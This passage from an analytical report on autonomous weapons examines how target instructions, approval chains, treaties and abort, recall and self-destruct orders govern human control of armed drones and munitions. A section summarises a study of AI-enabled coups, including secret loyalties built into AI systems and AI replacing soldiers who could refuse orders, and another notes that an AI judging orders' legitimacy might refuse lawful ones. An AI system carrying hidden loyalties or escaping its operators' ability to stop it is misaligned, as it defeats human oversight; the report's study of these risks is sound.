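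He replies that full permission doesn't defeat the jamming, because it only allows the munition to attack on evidence that is still poor. Instead, designers should decide before the mission what the weapon may still do in a degraded state. It could lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, follow a target, move, relay data or return. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh confirmation from outside for other kinds.

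This would shrink the sanctuary without removing it. An active air defence radar in open country might remain a permitted target, because the munition can detect its emissions and shape without a link. A launcher that looks like a lorry would probably need a person's confirmation, so jamming could protect it. The exception for targets that onboard sensors can confirm also has a drawback, since it lets the agent choose those targets when nobody can stop it. Under Oktenli's proposal, commanders would therefore still have to decide which targets they would rather miss than attack without a link. For the rest, they could send a weapon that is harder to jam, such as a drone controlled through an optical fibre.

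## Who may choose the targets

A commander who lets a munition keep attacking radars after its link fails delegates part of the targeting decision to the munition. Operators delegate part of it on every mission, even when the link works perfectly. How much they delegate depends mainly on how they describe the target.

### Four kinds of target instruction

The narrowest instruction specifies a single target, such as a bunker at known coordinates or a car that a pilot has picked on a screen. A person chooses the target, often from a picture a few seconds old, and can know what it is and what is beside it at that moment. The software only has to guide the weapon to it. The main risk is that the picture goes out of date. A bunker will still be in the same place in an hour, but a car may reach a crowded street in 20 seconds.

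An operator can also choose a specific group, such as a column of vehicles, and let the weapon select which of them to hit. The operator chooses the group shortly before the attack and can know where the column came from and where it is heading, but not which vehicles the weapon will attack. If an ambulance has joined the column and the operator hasn't noticed, nobody else is likely to stop the weapon from hitting it.

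A broader instruction gives the weapon a class of object, an area and a time window. Planners settle all three before launch, and the agent picks the individual objects, perhaps hours later. The planners can know what the area contained when they last looked, but they must estimate what will enter it afterwards. Suppose lorries drive in at random, six an hour on average, and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a rocket launcher. The probability of at least one such mistake in t hours is

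1 − e^(−0.3t)

The risk is 14 per cent for half an hour, 45 per cent for two hours and 93 per cent for nine hours, which is how long the Harpy NG can loiter. If traffic is spread evenly, halving the area reduces the risk as much as halving the time. Tight limits on area and time can therefore partly make up for the lack of an operator who checks each target.

The people who set these limits needn't be senior. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drone swarms that picked out targets by themselves in English woodland. One of the drone operators was a lance corporal.

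The broadest instruction is a mission goal. In a test in California that TechSpot described, the start-up Scout AI typed a command into its software, Fury Orchestrator. A large AI model, with more than 100 billion parameters, planned the mission and gave tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone. An explosive drone then destroyed the target. How much such a system decides depends on the wording of the command. If the command is "Destroy the lorry beside the hangar", the system decides only how to do it. If it is "Stop supplies reaching the front", the system must also decide which vehicles count as supply vehicles, and it might include a baker's van. The person who types the second command knows its purpose but can predict little about what the system will attack, unless somebody adds a list of permitted targets.

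### The Swedish drone test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge, without a person choosing the target. Amir (2026) reported the test in September for the technology site TechRadar, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. According to the headline, the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

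The drone was an ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems, and its AI came from the Swedish company Scaleout. "NATO-backed" probably refers to Scaleout's place in DIANA, NATO's programme for start-ups. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* mentions Scaleout's place in the programme. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that carried a summary of Amir's article, people set the drone's limits, pressed a button to start it and kept a pilot on standby, but the pilot never stepped in.

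The instruction was thus of the broad kind, specifying types of object and a bounded area. In American terms the drone seems to have been operator-supervised, since a pilot was ready to take over. InternetUA suggests that such a drone is practically immune to jamming because it needs no link to choose a target. That may be true of the choice itself, but the link worked throughout the test, so the test is weak evidence of how the drone would behave without one. The organisers also controlled the range and could know what was on it, so one successful strike there does little to show how often the drone would choose wrongly on a road that civilians use.

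Ranking targets by value makes a drone more likely to choose an object that it has mistaken for something more valuable. Suppose planners rank launchers above armoured vehicles, and the area contains one armoured vehicle, ten lorries and no launcher. The drone always recognises the armoured vehicle but mistakes each lorry for a launcher 5 per cent of the time. The probability that it mistakes at least one lorry is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and in all those cases it will attack a lorry instead of the armoured vehicle. Planners can reduce this risk by removing from the list any type of target that they have no reason to expect in the area.

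Ranking targets by value also leaves out their surroundings. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Planners can rate an engineering vehicle above a lorry in advance, but they can't know whether the vehicle will be parked beside a house. A map that excludes the village helps, provided that the drone's navigation is accurate and that no civilians have moved into the area where it may attack.

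### Control before launch

The Swedish planners made their decisions before the flight, and some writers think this can be enough for human control. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and former AI ethics official, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". American policy deals mostly with developing and testing such weapons, and Deveraux wants it to set out what a commander must do before using one.

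Deveraux proposes four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Under certification, the military would train and certify everyone who plans or carries out these missions, and one organisation, such as the Army's centre for artillery or for aviation, would take charge. Authority concerns who may launch. He thinks a commander has exercised the required judgment if a trained staff has planned a lawful attack as it normally would for other destructive munitions. He also warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.

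The restrictions would limit the types of target and the situations in which commanders could use the weapon. Deveraux would leave most limits to a checklist that staff complete for each mission, because sweeping rules would make the weapons less useful. For accountability, units would have to report and investigate any unintended attack, and the lessons would go to everyone who develops or uses the weapons, perhaps through a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents. For a mission like the Swedish one, certified planners would draw the map, a commander would approve it, and investigators would know whose decisions to examine if the drone hit the wrong vehicle.

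Saying that people are always in control is a weak assurance, because it is equally true of a landmine. Somebody designed the mine, chose the field and laid it there, yet it may kill a farmer 30 years later. Deveraux uses mines as a precedent for weapons that kill without direct supervision, but they are also the best-known example of weapons that keep attacking after the reason for using them has gone. His restrictions could prevent this if every mission had an expiry time. The expiry time would then provide the control, and human involvement in designing the weapon would add very little.

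Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also wants people to decide in advance, because some weapons act at speeds that don't suit human attention. A missile defence system acts too fast for a person to follow, while an undersea drone may do almost nothing for weeks, so anyone watching it stops concentrating. A swarm does too many things at once. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders would record what a weapon may do when they can't supervise it. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment people would want if they became unable to decide.

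The people who sign the directive would first have to understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, which is more demanding than completing a checklist. They would learn how it behaves through simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator could slow down a missile defence so that users could consider each decision, or compress weeks at sea into an hour. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

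But the comparison with medicine fails in situations that nobody foresaw, which are the ones in which people would most want a human to judge. When a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, a doctor can work out what the patient would have wanted, whereas a weapon with no link has to apply its directive without human help. Simulations don't fully solve this, because they cover only what somebody thought to simulate. Devitt accepts that a directive may not account for unexpected behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

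### Control after launch

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants human control to continue after launch because, it argues, users of autonomous weapons have difficulty anticipating and limiting their effects. According to Devitt's summary of its 2021 position, the ICRC calls for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that select and attack people, as well as those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to attacking military objects, for a limited time, in a limited area and away from civilians.

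A strict requirement would let an enemy with a jammer protect its forces from attack, as a slow recovery rule could. That is an acceptable drawback for a munition above a road. But when a drone is sent against a warship in the open sea, there may be no civilians for miles, so the rule could protect only the warship's crew.

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini try to avoid this problem by asking for different levels of control in different situations. In a 2020 article on meaningful human control, they write that a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack, that there must be someone who can be held responsible, and that a human should make the moral decision to use lethal force. They argue that no single rule can secure all this for every weapon, so states should agree on rules that link the required level of control to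 what the weapon attacks, where and for how long.

By default, a person would choose the targets. States could agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles, in which software chooses the targets and a person has a short time to veto the attack. This arrangement fits the evidence better than a single rule because a wrong choice is much more dangerous in a town than on an empty sea.

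However, the facts that determine the required level can change during a flight. Suppose planners send a munition to an empty area, leaving the operator only a veto, and refugees then arrive. The rules would now require a person to choose each target, but an operator who has lost the link can neither see the refugees nor take over the choice. Designers would therefore have to equip the weapon for the strictest situation it might meet, which is close to what the ICRC's rule requires, unless the looser levels were allowed only where the facts change slowly, such as far out at sea.

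### The American approval chain

American policy requires approval for a type of weapon rather than for each target. The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If it does, three people must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Approval is also required before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

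Once these senior reviewers have approved a munition that hunts launchers, they don't choose what it attacks on a given day. A commander decides where to send it, under the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot). The directive covers the use of weapons as well as their development, and requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment, but it lists no steps that would show they have done so. This leaves the gap Deveraux describes, because two commanders could launch the same approved weapon, one into a 5-kilometre square for 20 minutes and the other into a whole district for nine hours, and the senior reviewers might see neither plan.

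In June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive, which could have filled the gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September, and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan called for clearer definitions in it. The department does not seem to have published a new text by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some of the new guidance may never become public. The latest public version is still the one from January 2023.

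NSPM-11 requires an update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals". An AI agent is not an individual, so it can't be part of the chain, and some person must be responsible for every attack. But under this definition, that person could be either a general who approved a mission goal or a pilot who picked out a single tank.

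The memorandum also requires all AI adopted for national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". For a weapon in flight, this seems to require a reporting channel and a command channel, and a munition like the Harpy would not comply. But officials could also apply the requirement to the whole programme, in which case it would be enough to study the results of one mission and correct the software before the next. An updated directive would have to specify which reading applies, and that choice would affect targeting more than any new definition of autonomy would.

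*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) notes that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Congress may still add rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July, though that approval alone does not make them law.

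### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also changing who manages the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable set by a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command, a headquarters that runs American military operations, needs authorisation by law. If Congress doesn't pass a law,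 the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and to help the rest of the military use them. That sounds more like the role of a supplier than of a headquarters that selects targets. The existing combatant commands could borrow its drones and decide on attacks themselves, much as they now do with aircraft that the Air Force provides. But the mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power", so the command might direct attacks too. Whether it does will depend on the powers that Congress or the secretary gives it.

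### What the UN talks have produced

No international treaty yet specifies who may choose an autonomous weapon's targets. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The government experts who meet under it act by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Their task was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

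On 4 September 2026, the experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the clearest result by December. This was some progress, because in March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, had reported that international forums had no agreed definition. A shared description makes it harder for a government to avoid a rule by claiming that its weapon is something else. But it doesn't determine how large a weapon's search area may be or who must approve that area.

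Binding rules will take longer. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries accept it, so even one adopted at the November conference could not have been in force by December. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for more consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Its resolutions don't bind governments. States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as others did for landmines, but the countries that make most of these weapons could stay out.

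### Targets passed from machine to machine

These rules are easiest to apply when one weapon finds and attacks its own target, but armies are increasingly dividing that job between machines. Sweden has bought reconnaissance and attack drones that will work together through common software, according to *Sweden buys recce-strike vehicles, coupled by common software* (Hill, 2026). In Scout AI's test, one model gave tasks to others.

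A person can still be part of such a chain. Defence Industry Europe's *British troops trial first AI-enabled ground-to-air strike chain in Kenya* describes a ground robot that identified an armoured target and sent the data to a battlegroup's command, after which an HX-2 loitering munition attacked. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that AI would control a British swarm tested in April 2026, but people would decide whether to use lethal force. In both cases the messages pass through a point where somebody could refuse the strike, if they have enough time and information to judge it.

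If no person selects the target, each machine may appear to meet the rules while the whole chain does not. A reconnaissance drone that carries no weapon isn't a weapon system. An attack drone that hits only the target it receives looks semi-autonomous, even if no operator selected that target. CSIS therefore argues that the whole kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. This would close the loophole, but a network may combine different sensors and weapons every day, and officials can't review every combination. They could instead review the messages that carry targets, and require a named person's approval before any weapon acts on one.

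A valid authentication tag shows that a message came from a machine that holds the right key, but not that a person approved the target. Designers could give approving officers a separate key, which the reconnaissance software can't use, and have the weapon check for tags made with both keys. The log would then show who approved each target, or that nobody did.

A fully automatic chain can use a second machine to check the first, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example of one launcher among 99 lorries, only 15 per cent of the agent's target reports were correct. If a second agent of the same quality checks each report and its errors are independent, 77 per cent of the reports it confirms will be correct. Running the same software on both agents makes it easier for them to work together, but if they also see similar pictures, the second will tend to repeat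 the first's mistakes, and in the worst case the figure stays at 15 per cent.

### One leader and many weapons

People in the chain can also refuse an order because it is wrong. When hardline officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose weapons choose their own targets would need fewer people to agree to an attack.

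In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to take or keep power by force, which gives soldiers and officials a chance to stop them. That protection weakens if AI systems can do these people's work. The report describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that seem to serve the state, or a small group could get sole access to the most powerful AI.

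The number of people needed depends on how many drones each person can direct. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, by Prus, cites a company announcement that a single operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets at a Florida range in January 2026. At that ratio, 10,000 drones would need more than 3,000 operators. If each operator could handle 76 drones, the average in the second session of the Wing delivery study, about 130 operators would be enough. If the drones were given mission goals, one person might direct all 10,000.

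If each operator had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order and raising the alarm, at least one of 130 operators would almost certainly do so. With ten operators the probability would be 40 per cent, and with one it would be 5 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, because a leader who plans a coup will pick loyal people, which is much easier for ten posts than for 3,000.

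The objection that soldiers have often been a poor safeguard is a weak reason to remove their ability to refuse orders. Refusal can fail. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army went in without him and killed large numbers of people. Even so, his superiors had to find other commanders who would obey, and the plotters of the 1991 coup in Moscow were unable to do that.

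Drones still need people to charge, arm, repair and transport them, and these crews could refuse too. But a coup may last only a few days, and a mechanic who loads a drone in the morning may not know where it will fly in the afternoon. Drones also cannot run ministries or collect taxes, so a leader would still need officials later, though by then they might be too frightened to resist.

The AI itself could also be a safeguard. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check them for hidden loyalties. Such systems could provide some of the protection that soldiers now provide. But an AI that judges which orders are legitimate may make mistakes, and a commander can't rely on a weapon that refuses lawful orders. The manufacturer might not be able to step in either, because NSPM-11 forbids companies from keeping the power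 to disable AI systems that American forces depend on.

NSPM-11's emphasis on the chain of command protects well against a rogue officer or an outsider, since weapons that accept orders only from the proper chain would reject theirs. It protects much less against the person at the top. Dividing the authority to attack, through two-person rules or by giving separate commands their own weapons and keys, protects against that person more directly. Deveraux recommends, for military reasons, keeping launch decisions at lower levels. This would also help, because an unlawful campaign would then need the cooperation of many commanders and their staffs. AutoWarCom could weaken this protection if it both owned most of the drones and directed their attacks. If it only supplied them, a leader who wanted to misuse the drones would still have to persuade the commanders who use them.

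## How abort, recall and self-destruct commands work

A commander who chooses a lawful target may still need to stop the attack a few minutes later because the software has picked out the wrong vehicles or a ceasefire has begun. How much harm the weapons do after that depends largely on how long it takes to stop them.

### From fault to stop

Stopping a weapon takes four steps. Someone has to notice the fault, decide to stop the weapon and transmit the order. The weapon then has to carry it out, which assumes that its agent obeys. If N weapons each attack r times a minute, and the four steps take T minutes altogether, the number of engagements before the correction is at most about

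N × r × T

If 20 armed drones each fire once every two minutes, r is 0.5. They will carry out up to 60 engagements if stopping them takes six minutes, and up to 5 if it takes thirty seconds.

The formula assumes that the drones' shots are spread evenly over time. If one false signal sets off all 20 drones at once, they will carry out 20 engagements, and a thirty-second response will come too late to stop any of them. Over six minutes the worst case is 80 engagements, because a drone that fires at the start can fire four times before the stop takes effect. Ammunition also limits the total, to 40 engagements if each drone carries two missiles and to 20 if the drones are single-use munitions.

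Suppose the six minutes consist of four minutes to notice the fault, 90 seconds to decide, 10 seconds to transmit the order and 20 seconds for the drones to respond. Together the drones carry out ten engagements a minute, so transmitting the order instantly would prevent fewer than two engagements. Halving the time it takes to notice the fault would prevent 20. Better reports from the weapons may therefore prevent more engagements than a faster command channel.

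Even experts can take much longer than four minutes to notice a fault. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives examples from outside the military. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the cause. The people in both cases had far more instruments than someone watching compressed video from a munition.

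Operators can also lose time deciding whether to stop an attack. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call the power to end an engagement in progress "finger on the button" control. They found that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allowed for this power but gave no specific guidance on when to use it. They ask what an operator should do if a weapon starts attacking beyond its original targets while the enemy's autonomous weapons keep fighting without such a limit. An operator who has to work this out during the attack will probably be slow. A commander could settle it beforehand, for example by ordering operators to stop every drone after the first confirmed mistake. If this cut the decision time from 90 seconds to 10, it would prevent about 13 engagements in the example.

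The formula also assumes that every drone receives the order. Any drone that misses it may keep firing until its ammunition runs out.

### How much damage one fault can do

Scharre, then an analyst at CNAS, uses "damage potential" to mean the damage a weapon could do before its operators correct it. This depends on the warhead, the type of target, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach, as well as on delay and rate of fire. Sixty engagements with small charges in a desert may do less harm than one with a large bomb in a city.

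He compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all have the same seeker with the same fault. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. It can hit only one wrong target, within a small area, and its crew can prevent further mistakes by not firing again. A Harpy can also hit only one wrong target, but the model he describes can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall any that are already in the air.

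The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and can return to base. The seeker is equally unreliable in all four weapons, but the consequences differ greatly. One drone needs an operator's approval for each target, so the operator can refuse the next one after seeing a mistake. The other needs no approval, so it could keep attacking the wrong radars until it had fired all its missiles, and it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

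Scharre's greatest concern is that identical weapons share their faults. Thousands of copies of one program may all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. In the formula, a shared fault raises N from one weapon to the whole fleet. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of a type that they are operating at once.

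Scharre doesn't think better testing can remove the problem. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. This is a good argument for preparing to stop a weapon even after it has passed its tests. But a commander can't use the theory to estimate how often accidents will happen, and Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He makes a good case that its worst failure would be larger, but he doesn't show that it would do more harm on average.

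Militaries can limit the damage from the worst failure by launching fewer weapons at a time, or by limiting how much each can do without approval. Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard against trading software, called "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war like this, so militaries must build their own safeguards. If each of the 20 drones had to stop after one engagement until an operator cleared it to continue, they could make at most 20 mistakes, however slow the operators were. But such a limit would be dangerous on a ship's last defensive gun, which may have to fire at several missiles in a row.

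### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time, when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting could have prevented the attack, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

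Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft.

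After this, the Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic attacks. On 2 April one battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare to fire. But the battery was in its automatic firing mode, so changing it to ready also allowed it to fire, and it launched a missile. The missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter, and investigators couldn't establish why.

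Standby worked as a hold order, and the operator cancelled it with an action that seemed to mean only "get ready". According to Scharre, the operator either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. A design that required a separate instruction to restore permission to fire would have given the operator a chance to notice the mistake.

Scharre argues that these accidents didn't become mass shootdowns because people could halt the batteries once they saw something was wrong. This is plausible, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training and the first error could easily have recurred. Human control probably limited the number of mistakes, but a second shootdown still happened ten days after the first, despite the precaution taken in between.

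The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed part of the Patriot's friendly-fire problem to the system's design for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The 60 deployed Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in a million could have caused several shootdowns.

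The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Checks by operators would take time, and that delay matters less when nine missiles arrive over a month than when they all arrive within a minute. The panel judged that eight of the nine engagements were successful and that the ninth probably was. A slower procedure might have let a missile through.

More recent cases show that human control still depends on training and equipment. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4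 December. The three losses in Kuwait count somewhat against Scharre's view that people's mistakes tend to be one-offs.

### What each order leaves behind

Once operators have decided to intervene, they can choose between orders with very different results:

| Order | What remains | Can operators reverse it? | Main danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | An armed weapon that is still on its mission | Yes, by permitting the attack again | It may attack another wrong target |
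| Recall | A usable weapon and its records, if it can land | Yes, while it has enough fuel | It carries a live warhead on the way back |
| Disarm | An intact weapon with its explosive, keys and software | Depends on the design | The enemy may collect it, or civilians may handle it |
| Self-destruct | Debris, perhaps with unexploded parts | No | Blast and debris may hurt people, and investigators lose evidence |

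An abort ends one engagement but does not correct the fault that led to it. If a munition's software mistakes lorries for rocket launchers, the munition may attack another lorry after the operator waves it off from the first. The Switchblade 600 has a wave-off function, and its operator can prevent a mistaken strike by watching the next approach too. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the operator should also order it to hold fire.

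Operators can justify a reversible order on weaker evidence. Let C be the cost of stopping a healthy weapon and H the harm from letting a faulty one continue. Stopping is the better choice if the probability of a fault is higher than

C / (C + H)

Suppose a faulty weapon will do 99 units of harm if it isn't stopped, and a needless order to hold fire does 1 unit. The operator should then give that order if the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. If a needless self-destruct order does 25 units of harm, because it wastes the weapon and may hurt someone, the threshold for self-destruction is about 20 per cent. An operator with a slight suspicion can therefore order the weapon to hold fire, then spend a few minutes deciding whether to recall, disarm or destroy it. The firing also stops sooner, because the first decision is easy.

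### Orders, timers and sensed conditions

An operator can act on information the weapon can't sense, but the order needs a working link to reach the weapon. A timer needs only a clock, and a trigger based on a condition the weapon senses, such as leaving its permitted area, needs only the right sensor. Rockets and mines have long used all three methods.

At American launch ranges, a safety officer who works for the range, not the mission team, watches each rocket. If it is about to leave its safe corridor, the officer can send a coded signal that sets off onboard charges to break it up. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, its two boosters kept flying. The safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. That is quick for noticing, deciding, transmitting and executing together, since the break-up was plain to see and the officer had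 trained for such an emergency.

Newer rockets can destroy themselves without an order. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that safety staff set before launch, and destroys the rocket if it crosses them. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. An automated system doesn't have to wait for a person or a radio command, but the rocket can still be slow to break up. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the system set off its charges as designed, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk.

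A similar boundary for an armed drone would catch fewer faults. A rocket follows a planned path, so leaving that path is clear evidence of trouble. A munition that mistakes a bus for a launcher can attack it without leaving its search area. False navigation signals could also make a munition destroy itself inside the boundary, or cross it without self-destructing, unless it checks its position by other means. Ranges choose flight paths that keep debris away from people as far as possible, whereas a munition may be above a town when it crosses its boundary. Test missiles carry destruct charges too, although nuclear missiles in service generally do not.

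Some mines destroy themselves on a timer. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. It requires at least 90 per cent of activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

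If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. If the first mechanism performs no better than the treaty requires, the backup must therefore stop at least 99 per cent of the mines that the first one missed. The other 990 can no longer work as mines but still contain explosives, and the people clearing the field can't tell them from the 10 live ones. These design requirements don't show how well mines perform after years in storage.

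A timer also can't respond to events. If a ceasefire begins on the second day, a mine set for 30 days stays dangerous for another 28. A loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours, but if it crashes without exploding, it becomes a hazard much like a dud mine. A timer that disarms the munition before its fuel runs out, with an independent backup, would apply the treaty's two-stage approach to loitering munitions.

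A robot can measure elapsed time more easily than it can detect capture or immobility. A ground robot that has stopped moving may be stuck in mud, hiding, or waiting for orders. Someone who lifts it may be an enemy soldier, a child, or a mechanic from its own side. If a sensor wrongly detects capture once every 10,000 hours, an army that operates 500 robots for 100 hours each should expect five false alarms. If a false alarm disarms the robot, the army has to reset it, but if the alarm sets off an explosive charge, the blast may kill people nearby.

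### The loss of the S-70

Sometimes the only remaining way to stop a weapon is to shoot it down. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter destroyed one of Russia's own drones near the Ukrainian city of Kostyantynivka. The drone, an S-70 Okhotnik, was a stealth aircraft as big as a fighter jet and weighed more than 20 tonnes. Russia had probably built only four.

Neither government had commented officially when the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared. Analysts told the BBC that Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. In *Ukraine conflict*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Jennings reports that unnamed Russian officials said the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort had shot it down for safety reasons. But photographs of the wreckage showed that the drone had been carrying munitions, which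 Jennings takes as evidence of a combat mission. Russia could also have been testing the drone in combat.

The Kyiv Post described radio intercepts in which the fighter's pilot couldn't regain control of the drone and was ordered to fire, as concern grew that it would enter Ukrainian-controlled airspace. British defence intelligence concluded that Russia had lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, according to UNITED24 Media. A summary by Ukrainian News adds that Russia probably waited until the last moment, after trying everything else. The accounts agree that Russia lost control, but there is no good public evidence on whether jamming or a malfunction was the cause.

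The fighter's missile didn't depend on the drone's radio or software, so it could bring the drone down when an order could not. TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* explains that militaries testing such aircraft may fit self-destruct devices, but more often have a fighter ready to shoot down one that strays. It isn't publicly known whether this S-70 carried a self-destruct device. An escort makes sense for a rare prototype, but no air force could provide one for each of a thousand munitions.

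Waiting also let the drone come down in territory that Ukraine held, about 20 kilometres from the front line. If it was flying at 900 kilometres an hour, it covered that distance in 80 seconds, so the pilot would have had to fire at least that much earlier for it to fall on the Russian side. Russian commanders could have set a boundary before the flight and ordered the pilot to fire if the drone crossed it, much as safety staff do for rockets. But they might then have destroyed a drone that they could still have recovered.

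Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi judged from photographs alone that the drone's round engine nozzle and many rivets made it easier for radar to detect. Shooting the drone down kept Ukraine from getting it intact, but Ukrainian engineers still had plenty to study.

### Nyagudi's switching rules

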